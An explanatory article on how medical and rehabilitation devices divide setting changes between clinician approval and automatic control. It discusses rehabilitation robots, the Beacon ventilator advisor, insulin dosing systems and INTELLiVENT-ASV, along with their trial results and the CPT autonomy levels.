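# Clinician approval and automatic adjustment in medical and rehabilitation devices

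## Treatment settings, control loops and who approves a change

A device's settings are the quantities that determine the treatment it delivers, such as the fraction of oxygen in the gas from a ventilator, the dose from an insulin pump, the current of a brain stimulator, or the share of an arm movement that a rehabilitation robot does for the patient. Traditionally, a clinician chooses each setting, checks the patient some time later and chooses again. Many newer devices use an algorithm for part of this work. An advisory system computes a change of setting for a person to apply, while an automatic system changes the setting itself in response to measurements of the patient. Engineers often call advisory systems open-loop and automatic systems closed-loop.

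### Why settings have to change

A treatment setting that suits a patient today may not suit them next week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the reasons in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023): diseases advance, the body becomes more or less sensitive to a drug, and some responses vary with the time of day. Meals, movement or a second therapy can also disturb the response. Patients also differ, so a dose that worked for one is only a starting guess for another.

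Rehabilitation is meant to change what a patient can do, so the right device settings change during treatment. *Clinical efficacy and cortical network modulation*, a randomized trial of an arm robot for patients after stroke, set the level of assistance by the patient's score on the Fugl-Meyer scale, a 66-point measure of arm movement. Patients who scored 18 to 30 practised simple reaching with a lot of help, while those who scored 46 or above got minimal help or resistance to push against. Therapists then reduced the assistance as movement improved. Otherwise, the robot would have kept doing work that the arm could now do itself. Patients who tire need more assistance, and they need it within the same session.

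Therapists have usually relied on experience to adjust the difficulty of exercises. In *Assessment-driven selection and adaptation of exercise difficulty in robot-assisted therapy*, Metzger, Lambercy and colleagues (2014) instead used a hand robot's measurements of movement and sensation to select and adapt the difficulty for six stroke patients over four weeks.

### One loop, step by step

*Towards a Platform for Robot-Assisted Minimally-Supervised Therapy of Hand Function* describes a hand robot that follows a similar approach and is designed for therapy with little supervision. In one exercise, the patient avoids obstacles in a virtual tunnel. Before the first session, the robot measures how far the patient can open and close the hand and rotate the forearm unaided, and the software scales the tunnel to fit that range. After that, a five-step loop can adjust the difficulty.

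1. Measure: the robot counts the obstacles that the patient avoids in a block of exercise.
2. Estimate: the software turns the count into a percentage, which stands in for how well the difficulty fits the patient.
3. Choose: an algorithm compares the percentage with a target of about 70 percent, a level meant to hold the patient's interest without causing frustration, and computes a new difficulty.
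4. Apply: the new difficulty takes effect in the next block.
5. Observe: the next block produces a new score, which shows whether the change helped, and the cycle begins again.

Devices that deliver drugs or fluids work in the same way. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reviews machines that give intravenous fluid and names their parts. A sensor takes a reading, such as blood pressure. A controller (the algorithm) calculates a new flow rate from the error, which is the difference between the reading and the target. An actuator, here an infusion pump, delivers fluid at that rate.

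Estimation can go wrong even when the measurement is accurate. The FDA gives the example of oxygen delivery to newborns. The device should respond to the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so it has to rely on a pulse oximeter, a skin sensor that only approximates that saturation. The hand robot has a loosely similar problem, because a score of 50 percent might come from a weak hand, a tired hand or a bored patient, and each calls for a different response.

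*User-centered development of a personalized adaptive mirror therapy for upper-limb post-stroke rehabilitation* describes a virtual-reality system for arm training after stroke. The patient makes 12 reaching movements in a block. The task should get harder after 11 or more successes, stay the same after 9 or 10, and get easier after 8 or fewer. This loop is nearly the same as the hand robot's, except that in the fourth step the therapist makes the change and also chooses which of several parameters to adjust.

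Avital and colleagues found the same resemblance among fluid systems, where an advisory system and an automatic one can run virtually the same algorithm. Developers can make an advisory system automatic by connecting the sensor and the pump, or by dropping the requirement for a clinician's approval.

Removing the clinician's approval step can change the treatment even if the algorithm stays the same. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a clinical study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour from a fixed table, and a device that applies the same table more often. The more frequent adjustments may affect the patient differently, and the study did not test them. A clinician who approves a change may also have examined the patient, while the algorithm may rely on a single measured variable.

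### Three approval arrangements

There are three common ways to divide the work at the fourth step: the clinician must approve each change, the device makes the change unless the clinician objects in time, or the device makes the change and the clinician reviews it later. The quickest way to tell which one a device uses is to check what happens when the clinician doesn't respond.

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes similar distinctions in *CPT Appendix S*. CPT, or Current Procedural Terminology, is the set of codes American clinicians use to report their services, mainly for payment. The appendix sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes, and divides the autonomous class into three levels. The panel that maintains the codes accepted revised wording in May 2026. The current levels apply to the hand robot's difficulty setting roughly as follows.

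| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Nearest CPT level | How it could look on the hand robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician must approve | The setting stays as it was | Autonomous, Level I | The therapist reads a suggested difficulty and enters it |
| The device acts unless the clinician objects | The change goes ahead | Autonomous, Level II | The therapist sees the new difficulty during a pause and can cancel it |
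| The device acts and the clinician reviews later | The change is already in effect | Autonomous, Level III | The difficulty changes between blocks, and the therapist reads the record at the next visit |

"Autonomous" is the correct term in the first row because software that recommends a specific treatment belongs to the autonomous class even if a physician has to implement or reject every recommendation. The AMA defines "automatically" as describing how the algorithm gets from input to output, and doesn't specify who acts on the output. A system that engineers would call advisory can therefore be autonomous for billing purposes, which can mislead anyone comparing a product description with a code description.

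The other two classes describe what the software produces, not who approves a change. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a new parameter from it, and a physician interprets the result. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, that contributes to patient management. Adding, averaging or counting data does not meet this definition, so the hand robot's percentage of avoided obstacles would probably not qualify.

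The revision also tightened Level II, the middle level. In AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), Level II software "initiates" diagnosis or management options with an alert or an opportunity for override. The current text requires a reasonable opportunity to negate the action before it happens, but does not specify how much time is reasonable. A device that acts and sounds an alert at the same moment could have qualified as Level II under the old wording but would struggle to now. For Level III, the old text said only that contesting the action took a physician's initiative. The new text adds an expectation that physicians review performance, typically over several interventions. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, 43 codes now carry one of the classifications, including insulin dosing. These classifications are for billing, and device regulators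 use their own classes.

An override is a human action that replaces or blocks what an algorithm recommended or did. If a clinician must approve each change before it takes effect, they can override the algorithm by declining. If they review changes afterwards, an override affects only what happens next. A therapist can make tomorrow's exercise easier, but nobody can take back insulin that a pump has already delivered. A clinician who is too busy to respond delays useful changes under the first arrangement and lets harmful ones through under the second.

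Researchers can also measure an advisory system's agreement rate, the share of its recommendations that match the clinician's choice. The rate depends on which responses the researchers include. A high rate may mean that the recommendations are good, but it may also reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. One way to separate the two is to run the algorithm in shadow mode, on live patient data, without clinicians seeing or applying its output, so that it cannot influence their choices.

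### Fast and slow loops in one device

The hand robot example has had only one control loop so far, but a real rehabilitation robot has several that run at different speeds, and the approval arrangement can differ for each.

In the fastest loop, the robot measures the hand's position as it moves and adjusts its force many times a second. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) calls this low-level control. It covers position, speed, force and impedance, which is roughly how stiffly the robot resists when the patient pushes against it. High-level control sets the kind of therapy by determining whether the robot moves a passive limb, helps an active one or works against it.

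Difficulty changes more slowly, between blocks or between sessions, and the treatment plan may change more slowly still. *Effectiveness of Two Models of Telerehabilitation in Improving Recovery* tested a home programme after stroke in which patients trained for 45 minutes, four days a week. One group used a robot. A therapist joined one session a week by video to check progress and plan the coming week, and the patient did the other three without live supervision. The therapist and patient still decide the goal of the whole course, such as holding a cup again.

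When a fast control loop changes force in the middle of a movement, a therapist cannot approve each change, but can approve limits beforehand that the algorithm cannot cross. These can restrict a setting or how fast it may change. The FDA suggests several kinds of limit for automatic devices, including upper and lower bounds, a cap on the total delivered over time and a cap on the rate of change. For instance, an anaesthesia machine should never supply gas with less than 21 percent oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. Limits can also apply to therapists. In the stroke trial that used the Fugl-Meyer scale, therapists could adjust assistance only within a treatment algorithm that the researchers had fixed in advance.

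Ventilators nest their loops in a similar way. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* separates loops that control the machine from loops that control the patient's physiology. A data sheet may call either kind "closed-loop". A ventilator that holds oxygen at the 40 percent a clinician chose uses a closed loop to control the machine, but the clinician still decides the setting. It becomes an automatic system when it changes that 40 percent itself because the patient's blood oxygen has fallen.

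Even in automatic systems, a person usually sets the target. Avital and colleagues graded ten fluid systems on a four-step scale: manual control, a target set by the clinician, a target set by the system, and full automation, in which the system also decides what therapy to give and when to start or stop. None of the ten went beyond a target set by the clinician. Work with therapy robots is divided in a similar way. In *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a scoping review, therapists led the sessions in ten studies. In nine more, they set the goals and parameters while the robot ran exercises or gave feedback.

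Fallback modes and audit logs connect the loops to the people around them. A fallback mode is the reduced, usually fixed, treatment that a device gives when its automatic function cannot run. For example, if a sensor comes loose, a drug pump may continue at a preset rate and alert the staff. The FDA also calls this "open-loop", although no algorithm is advising anyone. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what the system measured, recommended or did, and of how people responded. Clinicians who review the treatment later rely mainly on this record.

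### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

Manufacturers and regulators often describe all of these arrangements as having "a human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase mostly serves to reassure. They ask whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or only when someone tells it to, who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. They also object to the loop metaphor itself, because in most decision software the result does not routinely flow back to where the data came from. That objection does not apply to therapy devices, because the patient's response does return to the sensor, and one can identify the step where a person is or is not involved.

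The phrase is also used inconsistently in medicine. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of devices that support blood pressure with drugs, treats it as a scale running from advice, through confirmation by a clinician, to high autonomy with an emergency override. Rehabilitation engineers can use it to mean physical involvement. *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) puts the therapist in the control loop by letting therapist and patient push against each other through robotic devices. The therapist's role there is to guide the movement by hand, with no approval step.

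*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These distinctions help, but a single label still cannot describe the therapist's role with the hand robot, because the therapist may be over the loop for difficulty and in the loop for the weekly plan. The FDA ties the level of automation to "a particular decision", which is a better approach.

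The person also needs to be identified. CPT refers to physicians and other qualified professionals, but the user of an automatic device may be a nurse, a relative or the patient alone at home. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that someone can intervene only with enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. They also distinguish a radiologist who corrects one patient's report from a designer who watches for drift across many cases. Both are overseers, but only the radiologist can help a patient whose current report is wrong.

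For fallback modes that need a human response, the FDA tells manufacturers to consider how long the user takes to react, whether the user can reach the necessary controls, and what training a safe response requires. A useful description of a hand robot at home would include all of this. It might read: "The robot adjusts force during each movement, up to a maximum set by the therapist. The software changes the difficulty between blocks without anyone's approval. The patient can stop at any moment. The therapist reads the scores once a week and can then change the plan." From this description, a reader could work out that a badly chosen difficulty might remain in place for six days before a professional sees it.

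## Systems that recommend a change and wait for a clinician

The Beacon Caresystem, from the Danish company Mermaid Care, recommends ventilator settings for patients in intensive care. It shows the settings on a screen, and a nurse or doctor has to enter them. Two randomized trials have recorded how patients fared with Beacon and how staff responded to its advice.

### How Beacon produces a recommendation

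Beacon uses sensors in the breathing circuit to record the flow, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide of each breath, and a pulse oximeter to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Nurses also take arterial blood samples from time to time and type in the results.

The software then fits a model to the patient. *Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of equations for lung mechanics, gas exchange, blood acidity and the drive to breathe. The equations are the same for everyone, but some of the numbers in them, such as the stiffness of the lungs, differ between patients. Beacon adjusts those numbers until the equations reproduce the sensor measurements. It can then predict what would happen at untried settings, for instance how acid the blood would become if the ventilator gave smaller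 breaths.

Next, Beacon scores the predictions. Most ventilator settings can do harm if they are too high or too low, and the protocol for the first Beacon trial, *Intensive Care Weaning (iCareWean) protocol on weaning from mechanical ventilation*, describes three such trade-offs. A high oxygen fraction may be toxic, while a low one may leave the blood short of oxygen. Large or frequent breaths can injure the lungs, but small ones let carbon dioxide build up and make the blood acidic. If the patient is breathing partly unaided, too much help lets the breathing muscles waste and too little tires them out. Beacon gives each of these six harms a penalty and searches for the combination of settings with the lowest total penalty.

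Beacon usually recommends moving to that combination in small steps. One recommendation can change the oxygen fraction by at most 5 percentage points, the volume of a breath by at most 50 millilitres and the rate by at most 3 breaths a minute. Most pressures can change by at most 2 centimetres of water, the usual unit for pressure in the airways. Pressure support is the push that the ventilator adds to a breath the patient has started. If its best level is 5 centimetres of water below the current one, Beacon recommends lowering it by 2, then 2, then 1.

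After the clinician makes the first change, the software waits 5 to 20 minutes for the effect to settle, refits the model to the new measurements and calculates the next step. The three steps take about half an hour. If the patient's response to the first step differs from the prediction, the second step may change. When no other settings would lower the total, the software stops recommending changes until the patient's condition changes.

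The screen shows the recommended settings next to the current ones, along with a hexagon that has one corner for each harm. A shape inside the hexagon spikes towards the harms with high penalties, and a second shape shows the prediction for the recommended settings. Clinicians can also enter their own settings and see the predicted penalties before adjusting the ventilator, although Rees and colleagues doubt that busy bedside staff will do so.

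The display's background turns green, yellow or red according to the highest penalty. The scale changes too, so a small shape on red can represent more harm than a large one on green, which could mislead a hurried reader. Rees and colleagues found recurring shapes in data from 95 patients but did not test how well clinicians interpret them.

### Disagreement without error

An example with two harms and invented numbers shows how the scoring works. In it, a ventilator can give a patient small breaths (A), medium breaths (B) or large breaths (C). Small breaths are gentler on the lungs but leave the blood more acidic, while large breaths are harder on the lungs but leave the blood less acidic.

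| Option | Penalty for acidity | Penalty for lung pressure | Total | Total if pressure counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

B has the lowest total, so the algorithm recommends it. Suppose the clinician is particularly worried about this patient's lungs and counts pressure three times as heavily. A then has the lowest total, and the clinician declines the recommendation. Neither choice is a mistake. Both are based on the same predictions about acidity and pressure, and they differ only in how much acidity is considered worth tolerating to protect the lungs.

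Beacon adds up its penalties without weights, but someone had to decide how many penalty points to assign to each level of acidity and pressure, and those choices have the same effect as weights. Rees and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the penalty functions subjective and defining "optimal" settings as the best according to Beacon's models, which may not be the best for the patient. One of their patients was so ill that even the settings with the lowest total came with severely abnormal lung pressure and blood acidity. Beacon still classed that patient as optimally ventilated because every alternative scored worse.

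Nimri, Oron and Muller (2022), in *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, compared an algorithm's changes to insulin pump settings with those physicians recommended. The physicians differed among themselves about as much as they differed from the algorithm. When physicians disagree this much, there is no single expert answer to judge the algorithm against.

A clinician may also decline a recommendation because the model's prediction is wrong, or decline a sound one by mistake. The ventilator settings look the same afterwards in all of these cases, so a reviewer can tell them apart only if someone records the reason.

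### Beacon in two trials

*Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Beacon's advice would get patients off the ventilator sooner. Nearly all the patients came from three London hospitals, which recruited between September 2017 and March 2020. The researchers connected Beacon to every patient but showed its advice in only one arm. In earlier studies, which lasted four to eight hours, the research team had operated Beacon. In this study, bedside nurses used it for as long as the patient was on the ventilator, and they could disregard its advice.

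The trial needed 137 patients in each arm, but the COVID-19 pandemic ended it early and the analysis covers only 112 in total. The median time from the start of ventilation to successful removal of the breathing tube was 10.1 days with advice and 9.5 days without it. That difference was not significant, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit.

Low blood oxygen was less common with Beacon. Blood samples showed it at least once in 16 patients in the Beacon arm (44 events) and 33 in the control arm (101 events). This is the most encouraging result for Beacon, but it was one of several dozen comparisons in an undersized trial. The pulse oximeter readings also support it less than one might expect, because the share of time patients spent below 88 percent saturation did not differ significantly between the arms.

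The paper's text lists 54 control patients and 58 Beacon patients, but its tables list 58 and 54. The tables are probably right, because their percentages match their patient counts. They show the seven deaths in the Beacon arm as 13 percent, which is correct for 54 patients but not for 58. The difference in low blood oxygen is large with either set of numbers.

The researchers compared each recommendation with the changes staff made to the ventilator settings over the next two hours. Staff followed the advice 88 percent of the time, changed nothing 9 percent of the time, and moved at least one setting in the opposite direction 3 percent of the time.

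The 3 percent includes cases where Beacon recommended two changes and the nurse made only one, even if that one was in the right direction. The 88 percent may include changes that the nurse would have made anyway.

Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024) tested Beacon on sicker patients in *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin-based decision*. They enrolled 95 people with acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and stiffen, at intensive care units in the United Kingdom, France and Austria. Recruitment began in March 2020, so the trial ran through the worst of the pandemic.

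The main outcome was driving pressure, the pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. Among the 67 patients whose driving pressure the researchers could analyse, it averaged 13.8 centimetres of water with Beacon's advice and 13.7 without it. Patel and colleagues suggest that the hospitals already ventilated patients gently enough to leave little room for improvement. When patients were breathing partly for themselves, those in the Beacon arm had better oxygenation for the amount of ventilator support they received. However, the confidence interval for this result only just excluded no effect, and the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

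More patients died in the Beacon arm (18 of 48) than in the other arm (12 of 47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The excess occurred entirely among patients who spent time on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and staff had to suspend Beacon's advice while patients were on it. Still, 95 patients are too few to rule out either harm or benefit.

Clinicians followed Beacon much less often in this trial. For the median patient, they followed about 66 percent of the advice on oxygen fraction and on the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and 44 percent of the advice on pressure support. For most of the rest, they made no change within two hours. They rarely made the opposite change for most settings, but the figure for oxygen is unreliable because the paper gives a median of 12.1 percent with both quartiles at zero, which is impossible.

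Patel and colleagues attribute much of the low uptake to the pandemic. They also suggest that Beacon's small steps may not match how clinicians work, since a doctor at the bedside might prefer one larger change. Their figure of about 60 percent is not directly comparable with the first trial's 88 percent, because it is a median of per-patient rates. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that uptake depends on more than the algorithm's quality. The first trial had super-users, refresher training and a telephone line staffed day and night. The second also had trained nurses and instruction at the bedside, but its staff were working through surges of COVID-19 patients.

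Two of Beacon's designers, Stephen Rees and Dan Karbing, are authors of both trials, and no independent group has yet confirmed the results in a trial of similar length.

### Insulin doses on the ward and at home

iNCDSS, a system that researchers in Shanghai developed for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, recommends insulin doses once a day. It uses machine learning to calculate doses for the next 24 hours from the patient's record, which includes finger-prick glucose measurements from before meals and at bedtime. A physician reviews the doses on the morning round and confirms or changes them.

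*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with dosing by senior physicians in 149 patients at three hospitals. Over five days, patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4 percent of the time within the target glucose range, against 73.6 percent in the physician group. The researchers had decided in advance that iNCDSS could be at most 6 percentage points worse. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so iNCDSS met that limit but was not shown to be superior.

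Only the physician could refuse the advice in this trial, since patients did not know which group they were in. Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9 percent), so the trial comes close to testing the algorithm alone against senior physicians. It provides little evidence about the value of the physician's review, because no group received the algorithm's doses without review and eight refusals are too few to learn much from.

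The patients were also fairly straightforward to treat. They had come to specialist diabetes wards mainly to get their glucose under control, and the researchers excluded people who had severe infections, surgery during their stay, or serious heart, liver or kidney disease. On a general ward, refusals could be more common and more useful, because a physician might know that a patient is about to start steroids or stop eating before an operation.

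An earlier trial, ADVICE4U, compared insulin dose adjustments by physicians with those by a program called DreaMed Advisor. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020), in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*, assigned 108 patients aged 10 to 21 to one or the other. All had type 1 diabetes and used insulin pumps at home. Both groups received new doses remotely every three weeks for six months. Patients spent 50.2 percent of the time in the target glucose range with the program and 51.6 percent with physicians, so the program met the trial's standard for being no worse (Healio, *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths*, 2020).

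Here too, clinicians could refuse the program's advice. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026), an account of a conference talk by Nimri, reports that clinicians accepted up to 97 percent of it. The patient or a parent may also have been able to refuse, since the new doses still had to reach a pump at home.

ADVICE4U could not show whether more frequent dose advice would help patients, because both arms had the same three-week interval between adjustments. The trial instead compared the quality of the doses. Nimri and colleagues suggest that many patients miss their glucose targets because clinicians lack the time or expertise to analyse pump data. If so, the main attraction of a program is that it could adjust doses more often than a busy clinic can. The researchers' press release, the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting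 equal clinical outcome* (2020), states that the trial's funding passed through the manufacturer.

Some newer systems send their recommendations directly to the patient, who approves them in place of the clinician. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial of an app that recommended new doses every week to people who inject their own insulin. Among 84 adults, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the app than with an ordinary dose calculator. In *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues (2026) also found that glucose control improved in 16 young adults who received advice every two weeks, but the study had no control group.

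Patients may be harder to convince than physicians. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial of ABC4D, a calculator that adapts its mealtime insulin doses to the user's past results. Patients accepted 78.7 percent of its recommendations, compared with 93.5 percent of those from a standard calculator. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the patients or the calculator failed, because someone who has lived with diabetes for years may have good reasons to distrust an unfamiliar dose.

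### What waiting costs

The most obvious drawback is advice that nobody acts on. Vizcaychipi and colleagues think that some of the 9 percent in their trial went unnoticed because Beacon ran 24 hours a day and the staff had other work. In the trial by Patel and colleagues, the median share of advice with no response ranged from 25 to 50 percent, depending on the setting. Some clinicians may have read the advice and chosen not to adjust the ventilator, but its settings would be the same if they had never seen the advice.

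The harm from a missed recommendation depends on what was recommended. A two-hour delay may do no harm if Beacon recommends slightly less oxygen for a stable patient, but it could be dangerous if Beacon recommends more oxygen for a patient whose blood oxygen is falling. Neither trial was designed to measure this harm, so it is still unknown.

Staff can also follow advice late. Beacon needs about half an hour to lower pressure support by 5 units in three steps if someone makes each change promptly. If the nurse took nearly two hours over each step, the reduction would take about six hours, but the researchers would still have counted all three recommendations as followed. Treatment can therefore be slow even when the agreement rate is high, particularly when the algorithm moves in small steps and cannot recommend the next one until somebody has acted on the last.

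Recommendations can also add to staff workload. In the first Beacon trial, staff changed the oxygen fraction 9.6 times a day with advice and 4.5 times without it. In the second, they changed the breathing rate 2.3 times a day with advice and 0.9 times without it. Beacon can also prompt staff to take new measurements, which may mean a nurse has to take another blood sample and enter the results. Some of the extra adjustments may be what the patient needs, but each takes a member of staff away from other work.

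iNCDSS seems to have had the opposite effect. The ten physicians who filled in a questionnaire gave it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time. That is a small group, and the trial did not time their work, but the result makes sense. The physicians were already going to see each patient in the morning and choose an insulin dose, so the advice replaced a calculation they would otherwise have done themselves. Beacon's advice can come several times an hour, at moments when nobody had planned to touch the ventilator.

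A developer could reduce the burden by making Beacon's steps larger, so that staff have fewer changes to make, but this would leave fewer chances to check the model against the patient's response before going further. The ventilator could also make the changes itself, as in the ACTiVE trial of automatic ventilation. Vizcaychipi and colleagues suggest that this might help with the advice that staff did not respond to.

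Patel and colleagues are more cautious, and say that anyone automating Beacon should first find out why clinicians disagreed with it. In one case from their trial, the reason is clear. Beacon estimates how much oxygen the patient uses from the gas going in and out of the lungs, and its model leaves out the oxygen that an ECMO machine adds directly to the blood. Its advice is therefore unsafe during ECMO, and an automatic version would need a reliable way to detect ECMO and stop.

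## Systems that change treatment themselves

Some ventilators already make the kind of change that Beacon can only recommend. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, adjusts breathing support breath by breath without anyone having to approve each change. Some insulin pumps and brain stimulators also adjust treatment automatically. A person still sets the targets and limits for all three kinds of device.

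| System | What it measures | What it changes | How often | What a person still sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilation | Oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide, airway pressures, the patient's own breathing | Size and rate of breaths, pressure between breaths, oxygen fraction | Breath by breath | Type of patient, target ranges, limits, when to remove the breathing tube |
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin | Background insulin and, in some systems, extra doses | About every five minutes | Target glucose, maximum doses and, in most systems, meals |
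| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Electrical activity near the electrodes | Stimulation current | From fractions of a second to minutes | Signal thresholds, lowest and highest current |

### Breath-by-breath ventilation

Staff first select the patient type in INTELLiVENT-ASV. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of the main trial of this mode, lists four choices: normal lungs, acute respiratory distress syndrome, chronically high carbon dioxide and brain injury. Each has its own target ranges, which staff can override at any time. For normal lungs, the targets are an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 percent and an exhaled carbon dioxide pressure of 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury. For patients with chronically high carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide range is 45 to 55 because their bodies have adapted to a level that would be abnormal in other people.

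If carbon dioxide rises above its range, the ventilator increases the amount of air the patient moves each minute. It also divides that total into breaths. Six litres, for example, could be 12 breaths of 500 millilitres or 20 of 300. The algorithm uses formulas named after the physiologists Otis and Mead to find the combination of breath rate and size that takes the least work, and recalculates it as the patient's lungs change. If oxygen saturation leaves its range, the ventilator adjusts the oxygen fraction and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.

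Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues (2024) limit the algorithm to a pressure between breaths of 5 to 12 centimetres of water and an oxygen fraction of 30 to 100 percent in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the protocol for a trial after heart surgery. The upper limit on oxygen has no effect, since 100 percent is pure oxygen. The target range for saturation protects these patients from too much oxygen by making the ventilator reduce the oxygen fraction when saturation is too high.

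The protocol also covers disagreements between sensor readings and blood samples. If exhaled carbon dioxide differs from the level in a blood sample by 5 millimetres of mercury or more, staff shift the target to compensate. If the pulse oximeter reads over 5 percent higher than the blood sample, they switch off automatic control of oxygen and of the pressure between breaths. They can leave automatic control of carbon dioxide on, so the ventilator may adjust some settings while staff adjust others.

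INTELLiVENT-ASV can also reduce its support as the patient recovers. It checks for at least five consecutive breaths that the patient starts, lowers support in stages, and lets carbon dioxide rise slightly to encourage breathing. It can then run a 30-minute test with minimal support. If the patient becomes unstable, the ventilator ends the test and returns to the earlier level of support. A clinician decides whether to remove the breathing tube.

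### Two answers on time spent ventilated

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Patients entered the trial within an hour of going on a ventilator. The researchers randomized 1,514 patients and asked for written consent afterwards. They did not obtain it for 313, so the analysis covers the other 1,201.

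The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died scored zero. The median was 16.7 days with automatic ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, which was not a significant difference. The other results don't suggest that the trial narrowly missed finding a benefit. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator in the automatic group and 2.6 in the conventional group, and 28-day mortality was 37.2 and 36.5 percent, respectively. Neither difference was significant.

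Ventilation quality was better in the automatic group. The researchers defined zones from favourable to critical, and The Bottom Line reports critical ventilation at 26.9 percent in the automatic group and 45.0 percent in the conventional group. However, only 13 percent of patients had enough data for this analysis. The measure may also favour the automatic system. In the heart surgery protocol, the zones depend on breath size, airway pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation, all of which INTELLiVENT-ASV is built to control. Severe low blood oxygen was also less common with automatic ventilation (16.0 against 21.1 percent), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

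A large review, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025), had led many people to expect more. It pooled the results of trials of 11 automatic systems in a meta-analysis. Across 51 trials with 3,929 participants, automatic systems shortened ventilation by 24 percent (confidence interval 18 to 30 percent). They also shortened stays in intensive care by 14 percent and probably made little or no difference to deaths. The review's search ended in February 2024, before ACTiVE had finished. Marcus Schultz and Frederique Paulus worked on both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

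One likely explanation is the care that control patients received. In some of the review's trials, these patients had ordinary care with no set procedure for weaning, the gradual withdrawal of ventilator support. A patient who was ready to breathe with less help at noon might wait until the evening for someone to notice, and a ventilator that checks continuously can save those hours. In ACTiVE, staff followed a written protocol for both groups and assessed patients at least three times a day, which left much less time to save. NEJM Clinician also notes that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in units with variable practices. The trials in the main analysis averaged 77 participants each, and their results varied far more than chance would explain, so the 24 percent is an average over very different situations.

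The mix of patients in ACTiVE also matters. Roughly half needed a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem. Someone who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest may have fairly healthy lungs but still need a breathing tube until they wake up, and better ventilator settings would not wake them sooner.

A smaller trial, INTELLiPOWER, also found an effect in only some patients. It gave 96 people three hours of automatic ventilation and three hours of conventional ventilation, in random order, and measured mechanical power, the energy the ventilator transfers to the lungs and chest each minute. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* (Serafini, Geerts and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic ventilation reduced mechanical power in patients making no breathing effort, but not in the group as a whole.

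A hospital might want automatic ventilation to save work, even if patients do no better. Several studies have found that staff adjust the ventilator by hand less often with INTELLiVENT-ASV, whereas Beacon roughly doubled some adjustments. Bernardi and colleagues warn that fewer adjustments don't necessarily mean less work, because staff also have to set up the automatic mode, take blood samples and deal with alarms. They designed their trial to count alarms as well as manual changes.

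### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that runs on the pump or a phone. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm uses recent readings to predict glucose levels, then increases, reduces or suspends background insulin. Some systems also give small extra doses when glucose is high.

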